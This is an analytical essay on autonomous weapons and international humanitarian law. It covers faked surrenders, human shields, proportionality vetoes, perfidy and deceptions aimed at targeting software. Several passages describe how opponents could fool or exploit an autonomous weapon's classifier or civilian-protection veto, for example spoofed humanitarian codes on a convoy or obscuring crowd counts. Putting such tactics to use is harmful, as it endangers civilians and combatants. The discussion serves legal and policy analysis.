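Armies can make their troops hard to tell from civilians without meaning to deceive anyone. Wood notes that equipment shortages in Ukraine have led both sides to use civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and rush troops into assaults. Armies that regularly use civilian vehicles this way have to mark them. Even so, an operator watching a muddy van near the front may be looking at an assault team, a casualty or a family leaving home. A machine that treated every van the same way would either let the assault team through or kill the family.

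### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

If machines cannot make these judgements, states could prohibit their use for this purpose. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 groups, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control". Heller reports that at least 70 states, including the United States and Britain, have backed the idea of such control, though they disagree about what it requires.

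If autonomous weapons were banned from targeting people, a fighter who faked a surrender would have to fool a human. Machines could still attack tanks, ships and radar stations, and Wood says that the vast majority of today's autonomous weapons target such equipment. Armies would therefore give up less by accepting the ban now than after buying large numbers of anti-personnel drones. The ban would not completely remove the problem of surrender, because a machine could still attack a tank whose crew was trying to surrender.

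The two reported cases of autonomous killing in Ukraine show how the wording of a ban on targeting people could affect which weapons it covers. The drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut were instructed to attack any target in an area, so such a ban should cover them. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was searching for propane tanks. Its makers could say it targeted objects, so a narrowly worded ban might not have applied to it.

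States discussed the matter in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. In August, the ICRC had published a working paper (2026) on what a binding agreement should include. The states there did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and the ICRC (2026) said it regretted this.

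Some critics would want limits even on machines that made fewer mistakes than people. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon never really decides anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people chose. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the machine still takes over a role that used to require human judgement, and that this change deserves moral scrutiny however the machine works. This objection is about what kind of killing is acceptable, not about whether machines are easier to fool.

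### How well people judge

Heller's first reply to Sparrow is that the law protects soldiers who clearly show that they are surrendering, whatever they secretly intend. An attacker who suspects a trick must still hold fire until the soldiers do something hostile, such as picking up a weapon. Sparrow, however, thinks troops may sometimes attack people who appear to surrender if they can reasonably conclude that those people are cheating.

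If Heller is right, the machine's task is much simpler. It has to recognise raised hands, and then recognise a hand reaching for a rifle. But opponents could still keep the weapon from achieving anything by repeatedly faking surrender, because a machine that followed his rule perfectly would accept the same unit's tenth false surrender as readily as the first. How much that matters depends partly on how long the machine can stay, since soldiers with their hands up are not shooting at anyone. A drone succeeds if it can wait until troops arrive, but not if it has only ten minutes of battery left.

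Heller also argues that people are no better than machines at spotting deception. Fighters have pretended to be civilians or to surrender for centuries, and he reasons that, since this usually exposes them to attack, they would have stopped long ago if it did not work. This shows that people are sometimes fooled, but not that they are fooled as often as a machine would be, since desperate fighters might keep using a trick that worked one time in ten.

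His evidence on fear is stronger. In an experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. Anxiety almost doubled the officers' error rate, to nearly 20%, which the researchers took to mean that an anxious officer shot about one surrendering suspect in five. In another study that Heller cites, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian military cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. A machine might therefore meet Sparrow's lowest standard without being very good, since it would only have to match frightened and exhausted people.

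Heller expects a machine to wait longer than a soldier would and gather more information before firing, because it has no life to protect. He is probably right about a drone operating alone. But if a machine were guarding a checkpoint, waiting would put the human guards at risk, and its designers might reasonably program it to fire sooner. A remote drone pilot is also out of danger, so armies can get much of the benefit of waiting without giving up human judgement.

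Distance does not make people reliable, though. In the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Heller also recalls the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The attackers had already assumed it was a Taliban base, and they took its arches as confirmation because a real Taliban base nearby had similar ones, even though arches are common in the region.

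Heller cites research showing that people who supervise machines also tend to trust a computer's recommendations too much, particularly when they are short of time, and that neither expertise nor warnings cure this. They can also trust a computer too little. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from their own combat system that showed it climbing. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, likewise argues that involving a person does not remove the dangers of AI-enabled weapons. He contrasts this with the example most people have in mind, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

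Heller would have people certify a weapon beforehand, when they are calm, instead of supervising each attack. They would choose a lawful class of targets and make sure that the weapon could identify those targets at least as well as soldiers do. This avoids relying on a frightened soldier or an operator who trusts the machine too much. But an opponent can change tactics after certification, and the weapon may then face a kind of false surrender that it was never tested on.

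Ray Ramos defends human judgement despite having more reason than most to distrust it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, his men fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

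Ramos thinks that software which flagged contradictions in his information might have prevented the mistake. He would still not let it choose whom to kill in close combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers weigh context and infer intent, whereas machines calculate probabilities. His story supports using software as an aid better than it supports relying on soldiers' judgement, because the soldiers in it had context and experience and still got it wrong. It does show that a person could answer for the decision, as Ramos did when he told his commander at once that it was his responsibility.

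Heller considers a case from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He concedes that if the guns look real and she shouts nothing to show that it is a game, a person would be better than a machine at seeing that the children are playing. He then asks what happens if the soldier has not slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die.

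### A fair comparison of errors

None of these studies tests Sparrow's concern. As Heller describes the police experiment, every suspect was either armed or surrendering, and nobody pretended to surrender and then attacked. The experiment measured how fear affects people, not how well they detect deception. Heller himself says there is no obvious way to compare how well people and machines recognise perfidy.

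A useful trial would show the same scenes to soldiers on the spot, remote operators, machines, and operators working with a machine's advice. Actors would play sincere and fake surrenders, civilians, and fighters dressed as civilians. The researchers would count how often each group shot someone it should have spared, and how often it spared someone who then attacked. They would need both counts because a machine could avoid one of these errors entirely by never firing or always firing.

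The results would also depend on how common cheating is. Suppose a very capable judge, human or machine, catches 60% of false surrenders and mistakes only 10% of real ones for tricks.

| False surrenders among every 100 | Cheats the judge shoots | Sincere people the judge shoots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 50 | 30 | 5 |

If fewer than about one surrender in seven is false, this judge kills more sincere people than cheats. A machine that accepted every surrender would kill none of the sincere people but let all the cheats go. The ability to read intentions may therefore be worth less than Sparrow's argument implies when cheating is rare, and a person who acts on suspicion could then do more harm than the machine. Good judgement becomes valuable when cheating is common, but Sparrow does not estimate how common it is.

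The choice of what to compare with the machine matters too. In another reply to Heller, Marta Bo (2025) disputes the whole "Humans vs. AWS" contest and the claim that machines will reach unprecedented accuracy. She has a point, and it also applies to some of the machines' critics, since a commander may not have a careful soldier to send. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and perhaps three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood argues that the law would require the commander to use the drone. In his example the drone kills every soldier, so apparently none gets to surrender, but the bomb would not give them the chance either.

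A trial comparing human operators with software would need several rounds, with time for the actors to study what had worked. People and machines might do equally well on the first day, but by the tenth the actors would probably have found a gesture that fooled the software every time. The human operators would have had time to learn the actors' tricks, but also to become tired, angry and quick to shoot.

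## Whether human shields change what an attacker may do, and whether they deter attacks

A human shield can stop an attack without deceiving the attacker, because the civilians beside the target are real. A soldier who identified everyone correctly would still have to decide whether to fire. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give a shield's life in that decision, and there is little evidence on how often shields deter attacks.

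### The rule in Additional Protocol I

Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids warring parties from using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from military operations, or from moving civilians for that purpose. An attempt is enough, so a commander who holds civilians beside a launcher to shield it breaks the rule even if the enemy bombs the launcher.

Under Article 51(8), the defender's violation "shall not release the Parties to the conflict from their legal obligations" towards civilians. The attacker must still check that the target is military, choose the weapon and tactics that endanger civilians least, and call off an attack if the civilian harm would be excessive. But the launcher is still a military target, and the attacker may strike it if the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

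The ban on using human shields applies beyond the treaty's members. In *Rule 97. Human Shields*, part of its study of customary law, the ICRC finds that the same ban applies in civil wars, although the treaty for those wars does not mention shields. But Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, reports in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* that experts still debate whether Article 51(8) binds states that never joined the treaty, which include the United States and Israel.

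American policy reaches much the same conclusion by different reasoning. According to *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, a guide for US soldiers and Marines, troops must obey the law even when the enemy breaks it. Israel's Supreme Court applied the ban on shielding to Israel's own army in 2005. Human rights groups had accused soldiers of making Palestinians walk through buildings that might be booby-trapped, and of standing them on porches to prevent gunfire. The court ruled both practices unlawful even if the residents appeared to consent, since people under occupation may not feel free to refuse.

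### Captives, volunteers and neighbours

Besides captives and volunteers, Gordon and Perugini counted people who lived near the fighting. They call these people "proximate" shields because they become shields only by being too close to a target, without doing anything or being forced to.

Attackers have little legal support for treating villagers as shields merely because they stay after an army sets up a base among them. Schmitt, who is fairly sympathetic to attackers on other points, stresses that shielding requires intent. Villagers may stay because they are old, ill, afraid of the roads or unwilling to abandon their belongings. They become voluntary shields only if they stay to hamper the attacker. Otherwise, the attacker must count them in full when weighing civilian harm. The army may have broken a separate duty to keep military objects away from civilians where feasible, but that doesn't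 reduce the attacker's obligations to the villagers.

The legal status of volunteer shields is more contentious. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, between 100 and 250 peace activists from some 32 countries travelled there to protect sites from bombing. Schmitt thinks such people take a direct part in the fighting, so an attacker need not count their deaths when judging whether an attack is lawful. He argues that volunteers can protect a target better than armed guards can. An attacker willing to take the risk can fight past guards, but enough volunteers would make any attack unlawful if their deaths counted in full. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court took a similar view of people who voluntarily shield an armed group, but it treated those forced to do so as the group's victims.

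Human Rights Watch argued the opposite in a 2003 briefing that Schmitt quotes. It compared volunteer shields to workers in a munitions factory, who help the war effort indirectly but pose no direct risk to the enemy. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation takes a middle position. A crowd that physically blocks troops from crossing a bridge may be taking part in the fighting, but people standing on a bridge under a bomber pose only a legal obstacle and keep their protection.

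Schmitt's position is somewhat circular. He would strip volunteer shields of protection because they obstruct the attack, but they obstruct it mainly because the attacker has a duty to spare them. Without that duty, most of the obstruction disappears. He could reply that volunteers would still deter attackers through conscience and bad publicity, but it would be odd for them to lose legal protection on those grounds. Schmitt accepts that his view also makes it lawful to aim at the volunteers themselves, though he points out that this would waste ammunition.

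Schmitt describes three positions on how to count people forced to act as shields when weighing the civilian harm from an attack. A few specialists would ignore them entirely, so that the enemy gains nothing from breaking the law. Schmitt calls this extreme, since the law almost never takes protection from one person because of someone else's crime. The British military's manual and Dinstein would give them less weight than other civilians. Schmitt, like Haque, prefers to count them in full because the protection belongs to the civilians, and he thinks most experts agree.

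Supporters of a discount have a loose precedent in munitions workers, whom nearly all lawyers regard as civilians but whose deaths many think should weigh less while they are at work. The analogy is weak because munitions workers help make weapons, usually by choice, while captives do no such work and did not choose to be shields. Schmitt adds that fighters tend to seize women, children and persecuted minorities, whom the law singles out for extra protection. During the Kosovo war, a discount would have given the lives of Albanian hostages less weight because their persecutors had seized them.

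His one concession to attackers is that, after counting every captive in full, they could go ahead if it remained unclear whether the harm was excessive. He admits that this gives civilians less protection in practice.

Schmitt also argues that attackers who doubt whether civilians are acting as shields should assume that they are not. If attackers doubt whether a shield is willing, they should assume coercion, and they should never treat a child as a volunteer. These presumptions narrow the dispute for autonomous weapons, because a camera cannot detect consent. Software that followed Schmitt would count nearly everyone in full, as Human Rights Watch wants. It would exclude people only if a human had established that they were volunteers, for instance because they had answered a public appeal.

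### The Pentagon's changing manual

The US military's 2007 joint targeting doctrine, which Schmitt quotes, held that captives used as shields kept their protected status and allowed an attack only if the harm to them was not excessive. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual of June 2015 departed from that. In Just Security, Haque objected that the manual gave shields no weight, and pointed out that it did not distinguish captives from volunteers, or people who physically block troops from those who create only a legal obstacle.

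The department rewrote the passage in December 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* quotes the new requirement that "feasible precautions must be taken to reduce the risk of harm to human shields". The party that uses shields is responsible for their injuries, but an attacker who neglects precautions may share the responsibility. Defence Online (2016) reports that, under the new text, shields are "generally" civilians protected by the ban on excessive harm. That word probably leaves room to exclude people who volunteer as shields.

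A further revision in 2023 addressed doubt about whether a person or object is protected. In earlier editions, the Department of Defense had resisted a legal presumption of civilian status, partly out of concern that it would increase the danger to civilians. The Lieber Institute post *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the new text, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A footnote qualifies this, and the post's subtitle calls the civilian presumption a "misnomer". In its announcement, the Department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity wars.

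The 2016 wording on shields seems to stand, since the 2023 changes concerned how commanders assess information and verify targets, and no later edition appears to have replaced it. But that wording may be a poor guide to how strictly American forces now apply the law. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement". This worried Human Rights Watch (2026) because his department had spent the previous year weakening the posts and procedures meant to keep its forces within the law.

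### When a hospital loses its protection

A launcher is a military target no matter who stands next to it, but a hospital becomes one only after fighters have used it to harm the enemy and ignored a warning to stop.

Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a hospital does not commit a harmful act by posting guards, treating soldiers, or holding rifles taken from the wounded and not yet handed over. Its staff may also carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Drone footage of an armed man at the entrance therefore does not show that the hospital has lost its protection.

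Schmitt mentions that US Marines seized a hospital in the Iraqi city of Nasiriya in March 2003, confiscating 200 weapons and capturing about 170 Iraqi soldiers. Troops inside a building can find out whether the soldiers there are patients and whether the weapons belong to them, which would not have been possible from a plane or drone overhead.

A machine could follow the rule on hospitals if people supplied the facts. For example, observers might see rockets leave a hospital roof at 10:00, and the commander might broadcast a warning at 10:20 with a deadline of 14:00. If the firing stops at 13:00, the fighters have heeded the warning and the veto stays on. If they are still firing at 14:00, the commander can switch off the veto for that building. The weapon would still have to compare the expected deaths of patients with the value of stopping the rockets, and it might find no lawful way to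 attack.

Fighters can exploit the delay by firing until the warning comes and leaving before the deadline. The attacker then loses the chance to hit them, but a strike at that point would kill only patients and staff. Troops under fire from the hospital's windows may not have to wait, because the treaty requires a deadline only where one is appropriate.

Schools and mosques have less protection than hospitals. They become military targets if their use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. When in doubt, attackers must presume that such buildings are civilian. They must also give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". So a surprise attack on a school that fighters have turned into a command post could be lawful, but the same attack on a hospital usually would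 not be. Software that treated all protected buildings alike would get one of these cases wrong.

### One launcher under two kinds of veto

A designer could build a veto that blocks an attack whenever a civilian is near the target. This is stricter than the law, which allows some civilian deaths. It is also much simpler than a veto that follows the proportionality rule, because the machine only has to detect people, not identify them or assess the target's value.

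Suppose a rocket launcher is parked in a courtyard with 15 civilians, and any strike on it would kill them all. Eight are captives, four are volunteers and three live there. While the launcher is idle, the commander judges that destroying it would justify at most five civilian deaths. When its crew load it and aim it at a crowded town, the commander raises that limit to 12. The law sets neither figure, and another commander might choose quite different ones.

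| How the veto treats the civilians | Deaths that count | Idle launcher (limit 5) | Launcher aimed at a town (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any civilian blocks the attack | Not counted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Everyone counts in full | 15 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Volunteers do not count | 11 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Volunteers do not count and captives count half | 7 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Neither captives nor volunteers count | 3 | Allowed | Allowed |

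The legal dispute makes no difference for the idle launcher unless the attacker takes the extreme view that shields count for nothing. For the loaded launcher, the outcome depends on whether four people are volunteers. If nobody has established that they are, they must still be counted under Schmitt's presumption, and the veto blocks the attack.

The judgement of military value matters as much as the count. In two of the five rows, the attack goes from forbidden to allowed because the commander's limit rises from five to 12. A camera might show the launcher's tubes turning towards the town, but not whether the residents have left or whether friendly artillery is about to destroy the launcher anyway. Someone has to provide a value before the flight, and it may be out of date when the weapon arrives.

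Estimates of harm are uncertain too. If everyone counts in full and the software estimates between nine and 14 deaths, the total may or may not exceed 12. Schmitt's concession would allow the attack if the civilians were captives, but a cautious program would hold fire. An opponent facing the cautious program could block an attack by making the number of people in the courtyard hard to estimate, perhaps with tarpaulins, without bringing in more captives.

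The two kinds of veto also differ in how many people an opponent has to seize to block an attack. If no other civilians are nearby, one captive is enough under a veto on any civilian presence. Under a limit of 12 deaths, the opponent needs 13 captives if each counts in full and 25 if each counts as half. The discount might discourage some opponents from taking hostages and lead others to take more.

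Neither veto removes the duty to look for a less harmful attack. The launcher may drive off alone in an hour, or a smaller warhead may disable it and kill two people instead of 15. If civilians are at a power station, Schmitt writes, the attacker should consider cutting the electricity somewhere else. A proportionality veto is harder to exploit if the system can search for such options instead of only accepting or rejecting a proposed attack. Under US Air Force doctrine, a higher authority will probably also have to review targets surrounded by shields, if time permits. A machine could follow the same procedure by reporting the shields and waiting for an answer.

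### Cases in which shields did and did not stop an attack

Schmitt describes three ways human shields might deter an attack. The attacker may be unwilling to kill them, may fear the publicity, or may conclude that the harm would be unlawful. He thinks the side using shields usually cares most about publicity. Moral reluctance and fear of publicity can't affect an autonomous weapon once it is in flight, so shields can then stop it only by triggering its civilian-protection veto.

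Most writers assume that shields deter attacks without measuring whether they do. The political scientist Kinsella describes the effect as presumed. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy holds that shields deter attacks more effectively when they are more likely to die, but gives no data. Searches turned up no study that estimates how much shields reduce the chance of a strike, though one may exist.

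Evidence from individual cases is mixed. In November 2006, Israeli forces trapped Palestinian militants in a mosque in Beit Hanoun, Gaza, and Hamas radio called on women to go there. According to Schmitt, women entered the mosque, dressed some of the men in women's clothes and shielded them as they escaped. The shielding clearly helped the militants, but so did the disguises, and it is hard to know how much each contributed. The shielding did not keep everyone safe, since the BBC report that Schmitt cites has a headline about women killed in the siege.

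Shields can also change how an attacker fights without stopping the attack. In April 2002, Israel sent infantry into the Jenin refugee camp in the West Bank instead of bombing it from the air, because of the danger to civilians. About 55 Palestinians and 23 Israeli soldiers died. The decision helped the fighters in Jenin, who could shoot back at infantry but not at jets. An army that could send in robots would lose fewer soldiers when it chose a ground attack over bombing, so shields would help the defender less.

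Other attacks went ahead despite the presence of civilians. During NATO's 1999 air campaign, Yugoslav forces allegedly herded civilians into a military camp in the village of Korisa, and nearly 90 civilians died when NATO attacked it. Shields can deter only an attacker who knows about them, and Schmitt's account leaves open whether NATO knew. The air attack near Kandahar that General Jones had to explain in 2006 also went ahead. Civilians died, but Gilmore reports that it was unclear at first how many of them insurgent fire had killed. Jones said that commanders often weighed whether to attack such targets, which suggests that shields sometimes deterred attacks, but he gave no numbers.

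The US-led coalition faced human shields on a much larger scale when it fought Islamic State in west Mosul, Iraq, and Raqqa, Syria. Flanagan (2022) examines whether the coalition broke its duty to take feasible precautions by failing to adapt its targets and tactics to the shields. Coalition strikes continued in both cities, so the shields did not give Islamic State general immunity, though they may still have prevented many individual strikes.

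Whether human shields deter an attack depends partly on how much the attacker cares about civilians. In 1997, rebels in Zaire complained that armed men were firing at them from crowds of fleeing Rwandan refugees. The presence of civilians did not deter the rebels, who responded by attacking refugee camps and often slaughtered the people inside.

A single case can mislead people about whether human shields deter attacks. In November 1997, Iraq's government feared an American-led attack and announced that volunteers had gathered at palaces and factories. No attack followed, but diplomacy is a more likely explanation than the shields. Iraq used shields again before December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed it.

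### Why the known cases mislead

Reporters and investigators are much more likely to hear about a strike that kills human shields than about one that a commander cancels. Suppose that fighters shield 100 targets and attackers spare 70 of them. If the public learns of 27 of the 30 strikes but only seven of the 70 cancellations, the attacker will have fired in 79% of the 34 known cases, and shields will look nearly useless even though they protected most targets.

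A complete record could also mislead, because fighters probably shield the things they most want to keep, and attackers most want to destroy those same things. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| Target | Struck when shielded | Struck when not shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 48 of 80 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Minor | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All targets | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

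Shields cut the chance of a strike on important targets by a third and on minor ones by two-thirds. Yet attackers struck shielded targets more often than unshielded ones overall, because most shielded targets were important. A researcher who didn't know each target's value would conclude that shields attract attacks.

Even counting shielded targets is hard. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel accused Hezbollah of using civilians as cover throughout the conflict. Human Rights Watch found only a handful of possible cases, apart from positions near United Nations personnel. A dataset built on Israel's account would contain many more shields that failed to deter an attack than one built on Human Rights Watch's, because many of the civilians Israel said were used as cover died.

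### How people judge strikes that would kill civilians

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what is at the target. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two countries and laypeople apply the proportionality rule. They checked whether the experts agreed with one another, whether answers changed with the relevant facts, and whether biases affected them. Experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts, but laypeople did not.

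That finding gives some support to leaving the judgement to trained people. But two officers can both allow more deaths for a more valuable target and still disagree greatly about how many. One might accept two deaths for a minor target and five for a major one, while another might accept 20 and 50. A programmer who asked them what limit to put in a veto would get answers ten times apart. As the title of their paper suggests, Statman and colleagues do not think the rule gives civilians dependable protection.

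*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) describes another experiment, in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings, where a state kills a particular suspected terrorist. This is close to the decision an armed drone's operator faces, although lawyers answering a questionnaire face no threat and can take as long as they need.

The American public seems to tolerate a good deal of harm to civilians. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror* reports an experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. Americans read that 20 Taliban leaders were meeting in a building with 40 civilians who knew nothing about the meeting. Asked to choose between an air strike that would kill everyone and letting the leaders escape, 66% approved the strike. Approval varied with the civilians'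 nationality, which has no bearing on proportionality. An OpenGlobalRights account of what seem to be the same surveys dates them to August 2014 and describes the sample as large and representative of Americans.

If two-thirds of Americans would accept two civilian deaths for each Taliban leader, fear of public anger at home may protect shielded targets less than their defenders hope. But people who approve of a strike in a survey might feel differently after seeing photographs of the dead. The 40 civilians in the scenario also just happened to be in the building, so Gordon and Perugini would call them proximate shields, not forced or voluntary ones. Judging by their published summaries, none of these experiments compares forced shields with proximate or voluntary ones, although the legal dispute depends on that comparison.

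### What better evidence would require

Researchers could make that comparison fairly cheaply with a survey. They would describe the same target and the same number of expected deaths to every participant, and change only why the civilians were there. Half would read that the enemy had forced the civilians into the building, and half that the civilians lived in it. If captivity lowers people's concern for the victims, more of the first group than of the second will approve the strike.

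The difficulty is finding enough officers. If approval were 40% in one group and 50% in the other, a study with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

people in each group, or 770 in all. With 331 participants, as in the experiment on targeted killings, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points. Adding volunteers as a third group would require several hundred more people.

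Surveys cannot show whether shields deter real attacks. Researchers would need military records of every target considered, including those that commanders decided not to attack. Analysts who didn't know which targets had shields would rate each target's importance. Other analysts would use the evidence available at the time to judge whether the civilians were captives, volunteers or residents. Comparing shielded and unshielded targets of similar importance would then show how much the shields changed the attacker's decision. Armed forces probably hold much of this material, but they have strong reasons to keep it secret, because opponents could use it to learn how well shielding works.

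An autonomous weapon's logs could provide unusually good data on whether human shields deter attacks. When a human pilot turns back, nobody can be sure whether the reason was the crowd, the weather or low fuel. An autonomous weapon can record that it would have fired if it had detected no civilians. Researchers could use those entries to count the attacks that shields prevented, though they would still have to investigate how the civilians came to be there. To learn whether a looser veto discourages shielding, they would also have to track opponents' behaviour for months before and after a rule change, in comparable areas with and without the change.

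## Whether deceiving a machine counts as perfidy

Unlike a human shield, a forged red cross or a false surrender works by deceiving the attacker. The law of war forbids some of these tricks, and perfidy is among the most serious. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on perfidy covers a trick that fools only software.

### What the law forbids

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of a legal guide from NATO's cyber defence centre, sets out four conditions that a deception must meet:

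1. It concerns a protection that the law of war specifically provides, such as the protection of medics.
2. It invites the adversary to believe that the law entitles them to that protection or obliges them to give it.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
4. Someone on the other side dies or suffers injury as a result. The ICRC also counts capture, but the United States does not.

Perfidy requires harm to a person, not just damage to property. Fighters who wave a false white flag and then shoot down an uncrewed drone, harming no one, have misused the flag but have not committed perfidy.

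The victim and the person deceived can be different people. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, takes an example from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender, then ambushes the troops sent to accept it. The email deceived whoever sent the troops, but those killed in the ambush may never have heard of it.

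Ruses such as camouflage are lawful even when they make an attacker hold fire, because they do not exploit trust in legal protection. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, hackers swap the symbols for friend and foe in an enemy's tracking system, so pilots call off an air strike and soldiers die. This is not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect troops from their own side's fire.

The separate ban on misusing protective emblems, in Article 38, applies regardless of intent or harm. According to Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or protective emblems signs and signals*, it also covers other recognised signs and signals, including the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property. But it covers only recognised signs. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, point out that a soldier who wears a false Red Cross armband to scout a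 prison camp breaks the rule, while one who only claims to be from the Red Cross technically does not.

They apply the same distinction to a hacked targeting database that lists a military headquarters as a hospital. If the headquarters directly plans and runs operations that kill people, they consider the hack perfidy. If the headquarters only handles supplies, they doubt that the hack is unlawful unless the database marks hospitals with a picture of the emblem.

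| Deception of a human observer | Perfidy under Article 37? | Emblem misuse under Article 38? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers raise a white flag, then kill those who approach | Yes | Yes |
| A soldier dressed as a civilian gets close to a guard and kills him | Yes | No |
| A red cross on an ammunition truck saves it from attack, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes |
| A soldier dressed as a civilian slips past a guard and blows up an empty fuel tank | No | No |
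| An inflatable tank draws fire away from a real one | No | No |

In *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014), the legal scholar Sean Watts uses "simple perfidy" to mean a betrayal of legal trust that brings a military advantage but kills, injures or captures nobody. Many attempts to trigger a civilian-protection veto would be simple perfidy, since the fighters may only want to survive. Article 37 does not forbid simple perfidy, and Article 38 forbids it only if the fighters use a recognised sign. Watts argues that states have narrowed the definition of perfidy over time.

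### Colombia's hostage rescue, 2008

On 2 July 2008, Colombian forces freed 15 hostages from the FARC, a guerrilla group, without firing a shot. Dehn's *Permissible Perfidy?* (2008) quotes a press account of the rescue. The forces invented an international humanitarian organisation and convinced the guerrilla commander that it would fly his captives to another camp. Soldiers and intelligence agents arrived in a white helicopter, some of them posing as a television crew, and later reports described a logo of a stylised red bird. After 22 minutes on the ground they took off with the hostages, then overpowered the commander and another guerrilla on board.

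Dehn, a US Army lawyer, considers the rescue alone a lawful ruse, because the bird was not a recognised emblem. But capturing the two guerrillas appears to meet every element of perfidy in Article 37, because they had let the helicopter land believing its crew were protected civilians. It would not be perfidy under the American view, which does not cover capture.

At least one soldier also wore a bib with an emblem closely resembling the Red Cross's. This was misuse of the emblem regardless of its consequences. Colombia's president apologised and said the government had not approved it. The ICRC complained about the emblem but not about the fake organisation. The UN Secretary-General and most of the world welcomed the rescue.

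Dehn thinks this reaction could mean that the law does not forbid perfidious capture in civil wars, or that people saw the captures as illegal but justified. He would regret either, because fighters who expect such tricks may attack real aid workers. An opponent could also use an invented humanitarian logo, like the red bird, that a classifier has learned to associate with aid convoys, and Article 38 would not cover it.

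### The boat strike of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, a US aircraft attacked a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. The New York Times (2026) reported that the plane looked civilian, carried its weapons out of sight and flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it. Officials separately confirmed to the Washington Post that the plane was painted to look civilian. The Philadelphia Inquirer also published the Post's report, as *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026).

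Perfidy is a crime only in an armed conflict. The administration maintains that there was one, but many specialists disagree and regard the killings as murder. If there was one, the dispute over perfidy is about belief and intent. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told the Times that the attack was a war crime if the disguise kept people on the boat from realising that they should flee or surrender.

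*Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, replies that a civilian appearance does not prove a specific intent to exploit legal protection. The plane's transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity, was sending a military tail number. The boat had also turned back before the strike, apparently after seeing the plane. An earlier Times article quoted a source who said those on board had spotted a military aircraft.

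These are good reasons for doubt, though the crew might have turned back from a plane they took for a civilian patrol. Geoffrey Corn, a former Army legal adviser, would ask whether the military had a credible reason to use an unmarked plane other than to exploit its civilian appearance. The Pentagon said it reviews each aircraft for legal compliance, but that does not answer Corn's question.

The plane looked civilian but broadcast a radio signal identifying it as military. Several experts told the Times that the signal did not make the attack lawful, since the people on the boat probably could not receive it. They assumed that lawfulness depends on what a human victim could perceive, which is harder to apply when the observer is a machine.

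### A convoy that fools only software

In their Lieber Institute post, White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a convoy on a contested road. An AI surveillance system classifies it as medical because it broadcasts recognised humanitarian codes, moves like an evacuation and matches entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation. Minutes later the convoy, which has no people aboard, releases armed drones that kill or injure defenders.

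Three of the four conditions for perfidy are easy to meet. Medical vehicles have legal protection, people were harmed, and whoever designed the convoy meant to exploit that protection. The fourth condition, that the adversary was led to believe the convoy was protected, is harder to meet because no person on the other side believed anything about the convoy.

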